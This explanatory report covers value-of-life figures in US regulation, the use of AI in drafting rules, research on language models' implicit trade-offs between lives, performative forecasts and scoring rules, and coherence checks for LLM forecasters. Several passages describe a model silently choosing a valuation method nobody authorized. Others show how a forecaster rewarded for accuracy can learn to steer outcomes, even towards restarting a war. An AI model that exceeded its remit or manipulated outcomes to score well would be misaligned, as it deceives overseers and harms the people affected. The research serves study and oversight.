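Even a perfect wage study would measure only how much extra pay people accept for riskier work. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) starts from private decisions, such as choosing a job or buying a product, and notes that governments pursue the same safety benefits when they invest or regulate. Using a figure from private decisions to make public ones also requires a moral argument.

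There is a good reason to base the value placed on lives on what people would pay to reduce their own risk. Suppose the people a rule protects also pay for it, and each would give $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. A rule that charges each of them $200 to remove that risk makes them worse off by their own standards, because they could have spent the money on something they needed more.

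One objection is that workers may accept $100 because the rent is due, so the figure partly measures how poor they are. Another is that a roofer has at least agreed to the risk and received something for it, while a family living downwind of a power plant has neither agreed nor been compensated. Better wage data won't show how much weight to give these objections.

### One value or several

Governments also have to decide whether to give every death the same value. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 because of legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The best argument for the higher value is that children have more life to lose and many parents would pay more to protect a child than themselves. The best argument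 for a single value is that the state owes its citizens equal protection, whatever their age.

Counting years of life instead of lives extends the first argument. Suppose one programme would save 40 people who each have 8 years left, and another 12 people who each have 60 years left. The second saves fewer people but more than twice as many years (720 against 320). Counting the time gained seems reasonable, since no programme saves anyone forever. But an 80-year-old may value the remaining years as much as anyone, and counting years makes that person's death a small loss. Britain's health service uses quality-adjusted life-years, which also weight each year by its quality, as *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes. An extra year for someone with a lasting disability can then count for less than one for someone in full health, which many people find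 unacceptable.

The sharpest dispute is over whether the value of a life should depend on income, especially between countries. The American value of $14.2 million implies that people should pay $142 a year to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. That is 0.2% of an income of $70,000 but 3.6% of an income of $4,000. A poor country that adopted the American value would make its people spend money on safety that they would rather spend on food or schools.

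But if the value falls in proportion to income, a death in the poorer country counts for only about $800,000. A cost-benefit analysis could then favour moving a dangerous factory there from the United States, even if it killed ten times as many people. Lower values for poorer people are therefore easier to defend when the people at risk pay for their own protection than when somebody else is causing the harm.

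### Official figures

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from adjusting the old figure for inflation and higher real incomes. The department raises the value as Americans get richer over time, but uses the same value for richer and poorer Americans.

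The Environmental Protection Agency has long recommended valuing a life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.8 million at 2025 prices, regardless of the person's age or income. Britain's transport department uses a little over £2 million per road death, roughly a fifth of the US transport department's figure. The gap is much wider than the difference in incomes, so it must also reflect the choice of studies and methods.

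In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean-air rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The change came in a rule on new gas turbines. The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given "a false sense of precision", particularly now that emissions are much lower. It said it would keep quantifying emissions until it trusted its models enough to value the effects. An agency spokesperson told The Republic that "not monetizing" health effects does not mean ignoring them, but Health Policy Watch found no analysis of health benefits in the turbine rule.

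The EPA may well be right that a single number hides a lot of uncertainty, but it didn't apply the same standard to costs. Its analysis of the turbine rule (EPA, 2026) gave dollar figures for costs while warning that they were probably too high, because the agency lacked data on the cheaper equipment that smaller turbines would use. Jeff Holmstead, a former Bush administration official, told WGBH that no law requires the EPA to value benefits in any particular way, but that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to put money values on both costs and benefits.

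The exact value placed on a life often doesn't matter much. For its 2024 standard on fine particles, the EPA estimated up to 4,500 fewer deaths and $46 billion in net benefits in 2032, with as much as $77 of benefits for every $1 spent. These figures imply a cost of about $600 million, so the standard would break even if each death prevented were valued at roughly $135,000. At $10 million per death, it would be worth the cost even if it prevented only about 60 deaths. The EPA could have published similar break-even figures for the turbine rule without claiming to know the exact value of a life.

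### AI in regulatory analysis

The department that publishes the $14.2 million figure also plans to write regulations with AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department had shown more than 100 staff how Google's Gemini could draft a rule, and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The presenter suggested that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He hoped to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. A leaked 2025 presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency had called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations.

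None of this shows that a language model has chosen the value of a life in a federal rule. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that drafting is perhaps what models currently do best in policymaking, and much of a rule's text contains no valuations. The risk is that a model's draft will include a value for a life and that staff who are mainly proofreading won't ask where it came from.

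The department's own AI policy, dated August 2026 but with its effective date still blank, requires a qualified and responsible employee to validate AI results used in final documents (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). But it also has the department destroy prompts and outputs after seven days unless someone has moved them into its official records. If nobody has, a court may be unable to find out a year later whether a person or Gemini chose the value.

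### The trade-offs in models' own choices

Researchers have tried to find out how models value lives when nobody gives them a figure. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people in one country or a number in another, and let them answer only "A" or "B". They then fitted a curve for each country, where N is the number of lives saved and a and b are constants:

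U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Two outcomes are equally valuable to a model if they have the same utility, U. By this measure, GPT-4o values one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

This result is alarming, but the formula can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose a is the same for two countries and b differs by 0.5. The exchange rate is then e^(0.5/a). If a is 1, the rate is 1.6 lives for one. If a is 0.2, which means the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices, the rate is 12 for one. A high exchange rate could therefore come from a strong bias, or from a weak bias in a model that is bad at taking numbers into account.

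The result also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 11 of the same countries. The model ranked them unequally when it had to favour one, but answered "No preference" in every comparison when it had that option. This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias against Americans. The forced choices are still relevant, though, because a limited budget can also force a choice.

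Newer models also rank lives consistently when they have to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models on lives grouped by country, religion and species, and on policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then did writing tasks in which good work would supposedly earn an outcome they had ranked high or one they had ranked low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance, while urging the models to try hard produced the better work 77% of the time. So the rankings don't seem to motivate the models. They could still affect a recommendation about whom to save, which this experiment didn't test.

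Wording also affects models' choices in other settings. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models allocating healthcare mostly chose to "decide randomly". They chose this option less often, though still in most trials, when the researchers renamed it "decline to choose". In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), all 12 models were more likely to look beyond the two original options when the prompt stressed resolving conflict than when it was neutral.

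The choice of model can matter even more. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money would make up for a user's discomfort. For a moderately painful stimulus, four models began to accept at €1 to €5 and GPT-4o at almost €150, while Mixtral rejected every amount. To find what value a model will use for a road-safety rule, a ministry can run its own question in several new sessions, as it would to find the model's default discount rate. It shouldn't try to predict the value from such experiments.

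### A rule that costs $400 million

Suppose a rule would cost $400 million a year and prevent 40 deaths a year, with no other effects. Its benefits equal its costs if preventing each death is valued at $10 million.

| Value used | Per death | Yearly benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport figure | $14.2 million | $568 million | +$168 million |
| EPA figure at 2025 prices | $11.8 million | $472 million | +$72 million |
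| Break-even | $10 million | $400 million | 0 |
| EPA figure, not updated since 2006 | $7.4 million | $296 million | −$104 million |
| US transport figure, converted to life-years | $5.3 million | $213 million | −$187 million |

The row with the outdated EPA figure is simply a mistake. A model can easily make it by copying "$7.4 million" without the year, and anyone can catch it by checking the source.

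The first and last rows are harder to choose between, because both are defensible and both start from $14.2 million. The last row spreads that sum over the 40 years a typical adult might have left, which gives $355,000 a year. It then assumes that the people this rule saves are older and would gain 15 years each. (Discounting the later years at 3% would raise the result to about $7.3 million, which is still below break-even.)

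The minister will probably approve the rule if the model reports only a net benefit of $168 million, and reject it if the model counts life-years and reports a net loss of $187 million. Both reports would use the same facts about the rule and correct arithmetic. A model that picks one method without mentioning the other is in practice making a decision that nobody authorized it to make.

More research on the rule's effects might not settle whether it is worth its cost. If preventing a death is valued at $14.2 million, the rule has to prevent at least 29 deaths a year to justify its cost. At $5.3 million, it has to prevent at least 76. If experts agree that the true number is between 30 and 50, the answer depends entirely on which of these values is used.

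### Finding the normative parameters and deciding who sets them

The value of a life is a normative parameter, a number that expresses a value judgment at least in part. Most analyses contain several, and a reader can ask the model to list them all, including those it set to zero or left at a default. For each one, the model should give the value it used, the source and price year, and the point at which the verdict changes. For the $400 million rule, the list might look like this:

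| Normative parameter | Value used | Verdict changes at |
|---|---|---|
| Value of preventing a death | $14.2 million | Below $10 million |
| Value of a life-year, if years count instead of lives | Not used | Below $667,000 |
| Weight on costs, if they fall mostly on poor people | 1 | Above 1.42 |
| Discount rate, if deaths fall ten years after the spending | 0% | Above 3.6% |

Each break-even point assumes that the other parameters stay the same. If the value of preventing a death were $12 million instead of $14.2 million, the verdict would change at a discount rate of 1.8% instead of 3.6%, so it helps to also ask for results under a few plausible combinations of parameters. The ordinary assumptions need checking too. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis in which correcting the EPA's assumptions and accounting errors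 turned a projected net benefit into a $670 billion loss.

If defensible ways of valuing lives lead to different conclusions, the choice should go to someone who has the authority to make it and is accountable for it, such as a minister or a legislature. The employee who checks an AI draft can confirm that $14.2 million is the current official figure, but usually has no authority to decide that counting life-years would be fairer.

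That body should set one value for all rules in advance rather than choose one for each rule. Suppose one agency spends $42 million to prevent three deaths, at $14 million each, while another turns down a programme that would prevent seven deaths for the same money. Moving the money to the second programme would save four more people. Setting the value in advance also makes it harder for officials to pick whichever number supports the rule they already want.

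A model can make the best case for each value, but it can't supply the authority to choose one. *Utility Engineering* proposes training models to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. In the experiment, though, the assembly was simulated from census profiles, so no actual citizen had agreed to the values the model learned.

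## Handling predictions that change their own outcome

Some answers change the facts that people would later use to check them. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, no bank can repay everybody at once, and within two days the bank has failed. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right from the start. Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't create this problem, because the prediction has no effect on the comet's orbit.

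A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". In the summer of 2014, one forecast put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. The true number was far lower. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* recounts that the forecast later got credit as a "call to arms" that helped bring about the international response.

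Both are self-altering predictions, which machine-learning researchers call performative. The outcome is a poor check on either, since the false rumour came true and the useful warning did not. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes both kinds in hospitals. If a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff may provide extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital. If a model rates a patient's chances as hopeless, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, although 40 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 and about 90 die, the model will look well calibrated in the records.

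### Whether a correct forecast exists

Let p be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and f(p) the true probability once people have read the forecast and reacted. The forecast is correct if

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point. Depending on how people react, there may be one fixed point, several or none.

Suppose a city may run short of water, and its residents save more water the more worried they are. If the forecaster publishes a probability p of a shortage, the true probability becomes f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Publishing 90% makes people save enough water to cut the risk to 18%. If the forecaster then corrects the figure to 18%, people relax and the risk rises to about 76%. Each correction changes the risk again, so it seems that no published forecast can be right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe this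 regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible. But the forecaster can avoid the regress by solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5. If the forecaster publishes 50%, residents save just enough water to make the risk 50%.

A bank run can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with

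f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This S-shaped curve has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper would be right if it published any of the three, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer one. But its choice affects the outcome, because the bank will probably survive if the newspaper publishes 10% and probably fail if it publishes 90%. The 60% forecast is also unstable. If the newspaper publishes 65%, the true risk becomes 66%, and if it keeps updating its forecast to match, it will end up near 90%. If it starts from 55%, it will drift down to 10%.

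The economist Herbert Simon found in 1954 that an election can have more than one forecast that would prove correct if published. At least one will always prove correct without changing who wins, but others may change who wins compared with an election in which nobody published a forecast.

Finally, suppose health officials close schools whenever the forecast risk of a major outbreak is at least 50%, and that closing them cuts the risk from 80% to 10%. Then no forecast can be correct, however much the forecaster knows. If the forecast is below 50%, the officials do nothing and the risk is 80%, so the forecast is too low. If it is 50% or more, they close schools and the risk falls to 10%, so the forecast is too high.

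The difference is whether the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Simon in a separate paper, proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction is continuous and the quantities have upper and lower limits, according to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023). For a single probability, a graph of f(p) against p shows why, with a diagonal drawn where the two are equal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so a curve without breaks has to meet the diagonal somewhere. The officials' curve jumps over it at 50%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

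The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, and that forecasters may never know this. The guarantee can also fail in a more complicated economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled trade under uncertainty and found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

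Forecasters can get round the jumps by randomising, but the resulting forecasts may be useless. In the outbreak example, suppose the forecaster randomly publishes 49% four times in seven and 50% the other three times. Outbreaks follow 80% of the lower forecasts and 10% of the higher ones, or 50% overall. Anyone who groups these nearly identical forecasts together will find them almost perfectly calibrated, although every one was wrong by at least 30 percentage points. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always achieve this sort of calibration, but that their forecasts may still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

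### Why a stable model may not be the best one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning with the example of a lender. If a model rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. The lender then retrains the model on new records that the old model helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining would leave it unchanged because it already fits the data its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, chiefly that small changes to the model have only small effects on people.

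A stable model does not always have the lowest error. In an example adapted from theirs, a group of very risky applicants default with probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the lender's forecast. (Lower Brier scores are better.)

| Forecast | True default rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83% (lowest error) | 77% | 0.1833 |

The 75% forecast is exactly right, but the exaggerated one scores better because it raises the default rate to 77%, and an outcome closer to certain is easier to predict. Neither forecast is good for the applicants, whose default rate would be close to 60% if the lender treated them as safe.

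The gap between the two scores is small here, but it can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model. It would still pass an ordinary check, because its predictions fit the observed outcomes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that an evaluator can use a model's own data to confirm that it is stable. Confirming that it is the best model would require knowing what would have happened under every alternative.

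### How scoring rules reward influence

The lender's exaggerated forecast got a better score than the honest one, which a proper scoring rule is supposed to prevent. The reason is visible if we split the expected Brier score into two parts, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, do:

expected score = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

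A forecaster's expected penalty is the sum of its own error and the uncertainty that remains in the outcome itself. If the forecaster cannot influence the outcome, it can reduce only its error, so it scores best by reporting what it believes. A forecaster with influence can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

Suppose a situation has fixed points at 5% and 90%. Both forecasts would be correct, so the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the 90% forecast, so the forecaster gets a much better score by steering towards 5%. That is desirable if the event is a bank run. But if the event is a ceasefire holding, and each side will respect the ceasefire only if it expects the other to, the forecaster gets the better score by making a forecast that restarts the war.

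In the outbreak example, the score does not reflect the danger. The best-scoring forecast that leaves the schools open is just under 50%, and the best-scoring one that closes them is exactly 50%. Both have an expected Brier score of about 0.25, although the risk of an outbreak is 80% with the schools open and 10% with them closed.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one correct forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the average error was 0.10, about the same as being 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. These were toy situations, so the figure is weak evidence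 about the size of errors in real forecasts.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast close to the truth if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

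Boeken and colleagues suggest two other ways out. One is to add a small reward for accuracy to the bonus that an adviser gets if the chosen programme succeeds. The other is to estimate the forecaster's error without the uncertainty in the outcome. If n similar cases get the same forecast p, and the event happens in a share s of them, the estimate of the squared error is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

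Suppose a model forecasts a 60% risk of an outbreak in each of 20 similar districts, and outbreaks occur in nine. The estimated squared error is 0.15² − 0.45 × 0.55/19 ≈ 0.0095, or an error of about 10 percentage points. The forecaster can't improve this score by making outbreaks more predictable. But the method needs repeated cases, so it doesn't work for a single election.

All these results assume a forecaster that understands its influence and tries to maximise its score. Whether an AI system behaves like this depends on how its developers train it. A model trained only on questions whose outcomes were settled before it made its forecasts gets no reward for steering, but a model rewarded for forecasts that people read and act on could learn to steer. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe a training method that treats the outcome as given while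 adjusting the forecast. This leads the model towards correct forecasts without favouring the most predictable future. If there are several fixed points, though, an accident such as the model's starting point may determine which one it reaches.

### How strong the effects are

Election forecasts are the best-studied case. In 2020 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result. In a game where voting cost money, such forecasts also made people less likely to vote. This is good evidence that forecasts can reduce voting, but a game can't show how large the effect is in a real election.

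Field studies suggest news that a race is close has only a small effect on turnout. *When Predictions Become News* describes an experiment in Massachusetts, where a state legislative election was rerun after a tie. Researchers told randomly chosen voters about the close result, which barely changed turnout. Showing voters different polls also had little effect in large experiments. In Swiss referendums, widely publicised close polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points.

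Forecasts can also change which candidate people support, though these effects may partly cancel out. Besco (2016) found in a survey experiment that American partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. But *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) notes that some voters move towards the trailing party instead, and that researchers disagree about how strong both effects are.

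Even a small effect can decide a very close race. Suppose a candidate leads by 50.2% to 49.8%, and a confident forecast causes one in a hundred of the leader's supporters to stay at home. The leader then gets only 49.7 votes for every 49.8 cast for the opponent, and loses. With a lead of 52% to 48%, the leader would still win despite the same drop in turnout.

Prediction markets may make such effects more common, now that CNN broadcasts prices from the market operator Kalshi. *When Predictions Become News* predicts that people will try to manipulate these prices, as they have before. During a Berlin election in 1999, a party emailed its members urging them to buy its contracts because many citizens mistook the price for a poll result. Such attempts usually fail in large markets. In October 2012, a large order raised the price of Mitt Romney's contract from about 41 to 49 cents, but the price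 soon fell back. The article's author has consulted for an investor in Kalshi, though the field studies it cites don't depend on the author's judgment.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that market prices influence donors, journalists and party leaders more than they influence ordinary voters, and that lasting price changes matter most. Donald Trump's price on the prediction market Polymarket rose by 11 cents after the June 2024 debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its pre-debate level. After the assassination attempt in July, it rose by 11 cents and stayed there. The argument is plausible, but Nechepurenko measures prices, not donations, news coverage or votes, so the study is weak evidence that prices changed anyone's behaviour.

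The dispute over pandemic models is harder to settle. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public acted to slow the coronavirus. The government then imposed a lockdown and people changed their habits. Critics cited the lower death toll as proof that the projection was too high, while defenders credited the warning with saving lives. As with the 2009 stimulus, the outcome alone can't show who was right. A fairer test is to run the model with the measures people actually took and compare its results with the recorded deaths. That would test the model, but it wouldn't show whether the projection caused the lockdown. Ministers might have imposed one anyway after seeing hospitals overwhelmed in Italy. The claim that the 2014 forecast helped stop Ebola has the same weakness.

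### Four remedies and their costs

The table applies four remedies to the outbreak example, with 100 similar districts whose officials close the schools if they receive a warning.

| Remedy | What the forecaster does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the forecast | Seals it until the season is over | Nobody can act on it |
| Publish by lot | Warns 50 districts chosen at random and seals the forecasts for the other 50 | Half the districts get no warning |
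| Condition on the response | Publishes "80% if schools stay open, 10% if they close" | One of the two figures will go untested in each district |
| Forecast an upstream cause | Publishes how many infected travellers will arrive this week | Someone still has to work out the risk of an outbreak |

Withholding a forecast makes sense when its only purpose is to test the model, as with the sealed forecast of school attendance, but not when the forecast is meant to warn people.

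Publishing the forecast in randomly chosen districts gives the most information. If the forecaster is right, about 40 of the 50 unwarned districts will have an outbreak, compared with five of the warned ones, so the evaluator can check the forecast and measure the effect of publishing it. But warnings would have prevented about 35 of those 40 outbreaks. No government should accept that harm from a dangerous disease, though it might accept withholding some forecasts of library visits. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a similar trade-off in German employment records. When job centres use a model's predictions to decide who gets training, assigning training to more people weakens the guarantees about how well the model will work for the whole population.

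For most policy questions, the best of the four remedies is to make the forecast conditional on the response. The forecast "80% if schools stay open, 10% if they close" can be correct even though no single number could be. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the responses it names. If parents who read "80%" keep their children at home, the risk with open schools will be lower than 80%, and the forecaster should add attendance to the conditions. The adviser is again scored only on the option somebody chooses, so a dishonest adviser can misstate the other figure.

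Predictions about upstream causes are easier to check because people react too late to change those causes. A forecaster can predict rainfall instead of flood damage, or a bank's cash reserves instead of a run. Very short-term forecasts work for a similar reason. Boeken and colleagues cite a team that forecast Covid cases only over periods too brief for new public health measures to have much effect. Such forecasts are a good test of how well a model captures the present situation, but a minister can't use them to find out what will happen if schools close for a term.

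A reader who gets a single probability from a language model can ask who is likely to act on it and whether it already accounts for their reaction. If the model's answer leaves this unclear, the reader should ask for a separate probability for each likely reaction.

### When millions consult one model

An adviser with few clients can usually ignore its own influence. Suppose the adviser's water forecast puts the risk at 90%, and the reaction to it is proportional to the share of the city's residents who see it. If only 1% see it, the risk falls to 89.3%, so the forecast is nearly right. If half see it, the risk falls to 54%, and if all of them do, it falls to 18%. The forecast's error therefore grows from less than 1 percentage point to 72 as more residents see it.

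Using one model also makes people's mistakes alike. If a thousand advisers misjudge the traffic after a concert in different ways, their clients will spread out over several roads, but if everyone asks one navigation system, they may all take the same country road and make it the slowest, as in an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues. A small trial may not reveal the problem. Rodemann and colleagues ask how well a routing app tested on selected drivers in San Francisco would work for the whole Bay Area. The trial could go perfectly because too few drivers changed their route to cause a jam.

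Having many small forecasters also limits the incentive to steer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a prediction market where each trader has little weight, the price settles close to a fixed point, since no trader can gain much by moving the outcome. A dominant model has no such limit. Fybish and Susnjak describe performative power, a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour. A firm with a lot of it can use its predictions to steer people towards whatever is most profitable.

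With a language model, this influence may be hard to see because the forecasts appear in private conversations. If a million depositors separately ask one model whether their bank is safe, its answers can have the same effect as a newspaper headline. Each depositor sees only one answer, and usually only the developer can count all of them. If a run then causes the bank to fail, an outsider who checks the model's forecast against the failure can't tell how much of the run the model caused.

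## Using tests that need no outcome

A reader who can't check an answer against an outcome can still check it against other answers. The model's replies to related questions may contradict it, other forecasters may disagree with it, or another AI may find a mistake in it. These checks are quick and catch many bad answers, but a false answer that is consistent with the others will pass them all.

### Dutch books

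If a model gives a government a 60% chance of surviving the winter and a 50% chance of falling, we can tell before spring that at least one number is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that they are coherent exactly when nobody can make a certain profit by betting against them. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

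Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a profit) in forecasts of stock returns. In one bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock the next day, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high. A trader could buy a $100 bet on the fall for $40.00 and one on the rise for $38.33, sell a $100 bet on "either" for $81.67, and keep the $3.34 difference whatever the stock did. If either event happened, the trader would collect $100 and pay out $100. If neither did, no further money would change hands.

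Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit as a share of the total size of the bets. Here it is $3.34 on $300, or 1.1%. The smallest correction that makes the probabilities consistent is the same size. It raises the first two by 1.1 percentage points and lowers the third by 1.1. With more events, a computer searches for the most profitable combination of bets.

Fifteen models received the last 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the probability of each of 14 events on the next day, with a separate session for each event. Over 100 such cases, the average certain profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores (lower is better) ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

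Asking each question in a separate session makes incoherence easier to detect. When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because it could make the related numbers add up. A reader who asks for a list of probabilities in one conversation may therefore get consistent numbers that hide the problem. Repeating a question doesn't help much either, because 95% of this model's answers were identical in all five runs.

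Andrews and Sarkar gave the same model irrelevant details, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of these details made the model less coherent, and the worst increased incoherence about tenfold. Some sensible additions also increased it, including a news headline about the company and instructions on how to make the forecast.

The test works just as well on distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead and found average guaranteed profits of 0.7% to 0.8%, three to four times the average for the next day. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the guaranteed profits show that some of them are wrong.

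### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A model that is certain every carbon tax will fail is coherent too. Coherence is useful evidence about accuracy only if incoherent models tend to be inaccurate, and whether they do depends on which questions the evaluator asks.

An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight models. The table shows five of the checks. The last two columns give the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score on two sets of questions, so a high correlation means that the check is a good guide to accuracy.

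| Check | Would "always 50%" pass? | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 100% | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P or Q = P + (Q without P) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P × (Q if P) = both P and Q | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks. The other three include the two that best predict accuracy, both of which involve conditional probabilities. The simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, is a poor guide to accuracy on its own.

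Even the high correlations between consistency and accuracy do not show that one causes the other, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy a check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate. Training a model to pass these tests might likewise make it better at passing them without improving its forecasts.

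The checks are still worth running on questions about the distant future. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on events due by 2028, and anyone can run them on a new model today.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecaster's answers with other people's, while coherence tests compare one forecaster's answers with each other. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for distant events. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to settle on.

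The method did well where outcomes were available. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group could win a prize for being close to the truth, a second for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a measure that used the full range of each forecast, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

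In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions that nobody could resolve. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID deaths with no change in policy, and under 11 policies and two combinations of them. The forecasters had to assume that each policy started immediately, so that the circumstances in which a government might adopt it wouldn't distort the comparison. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

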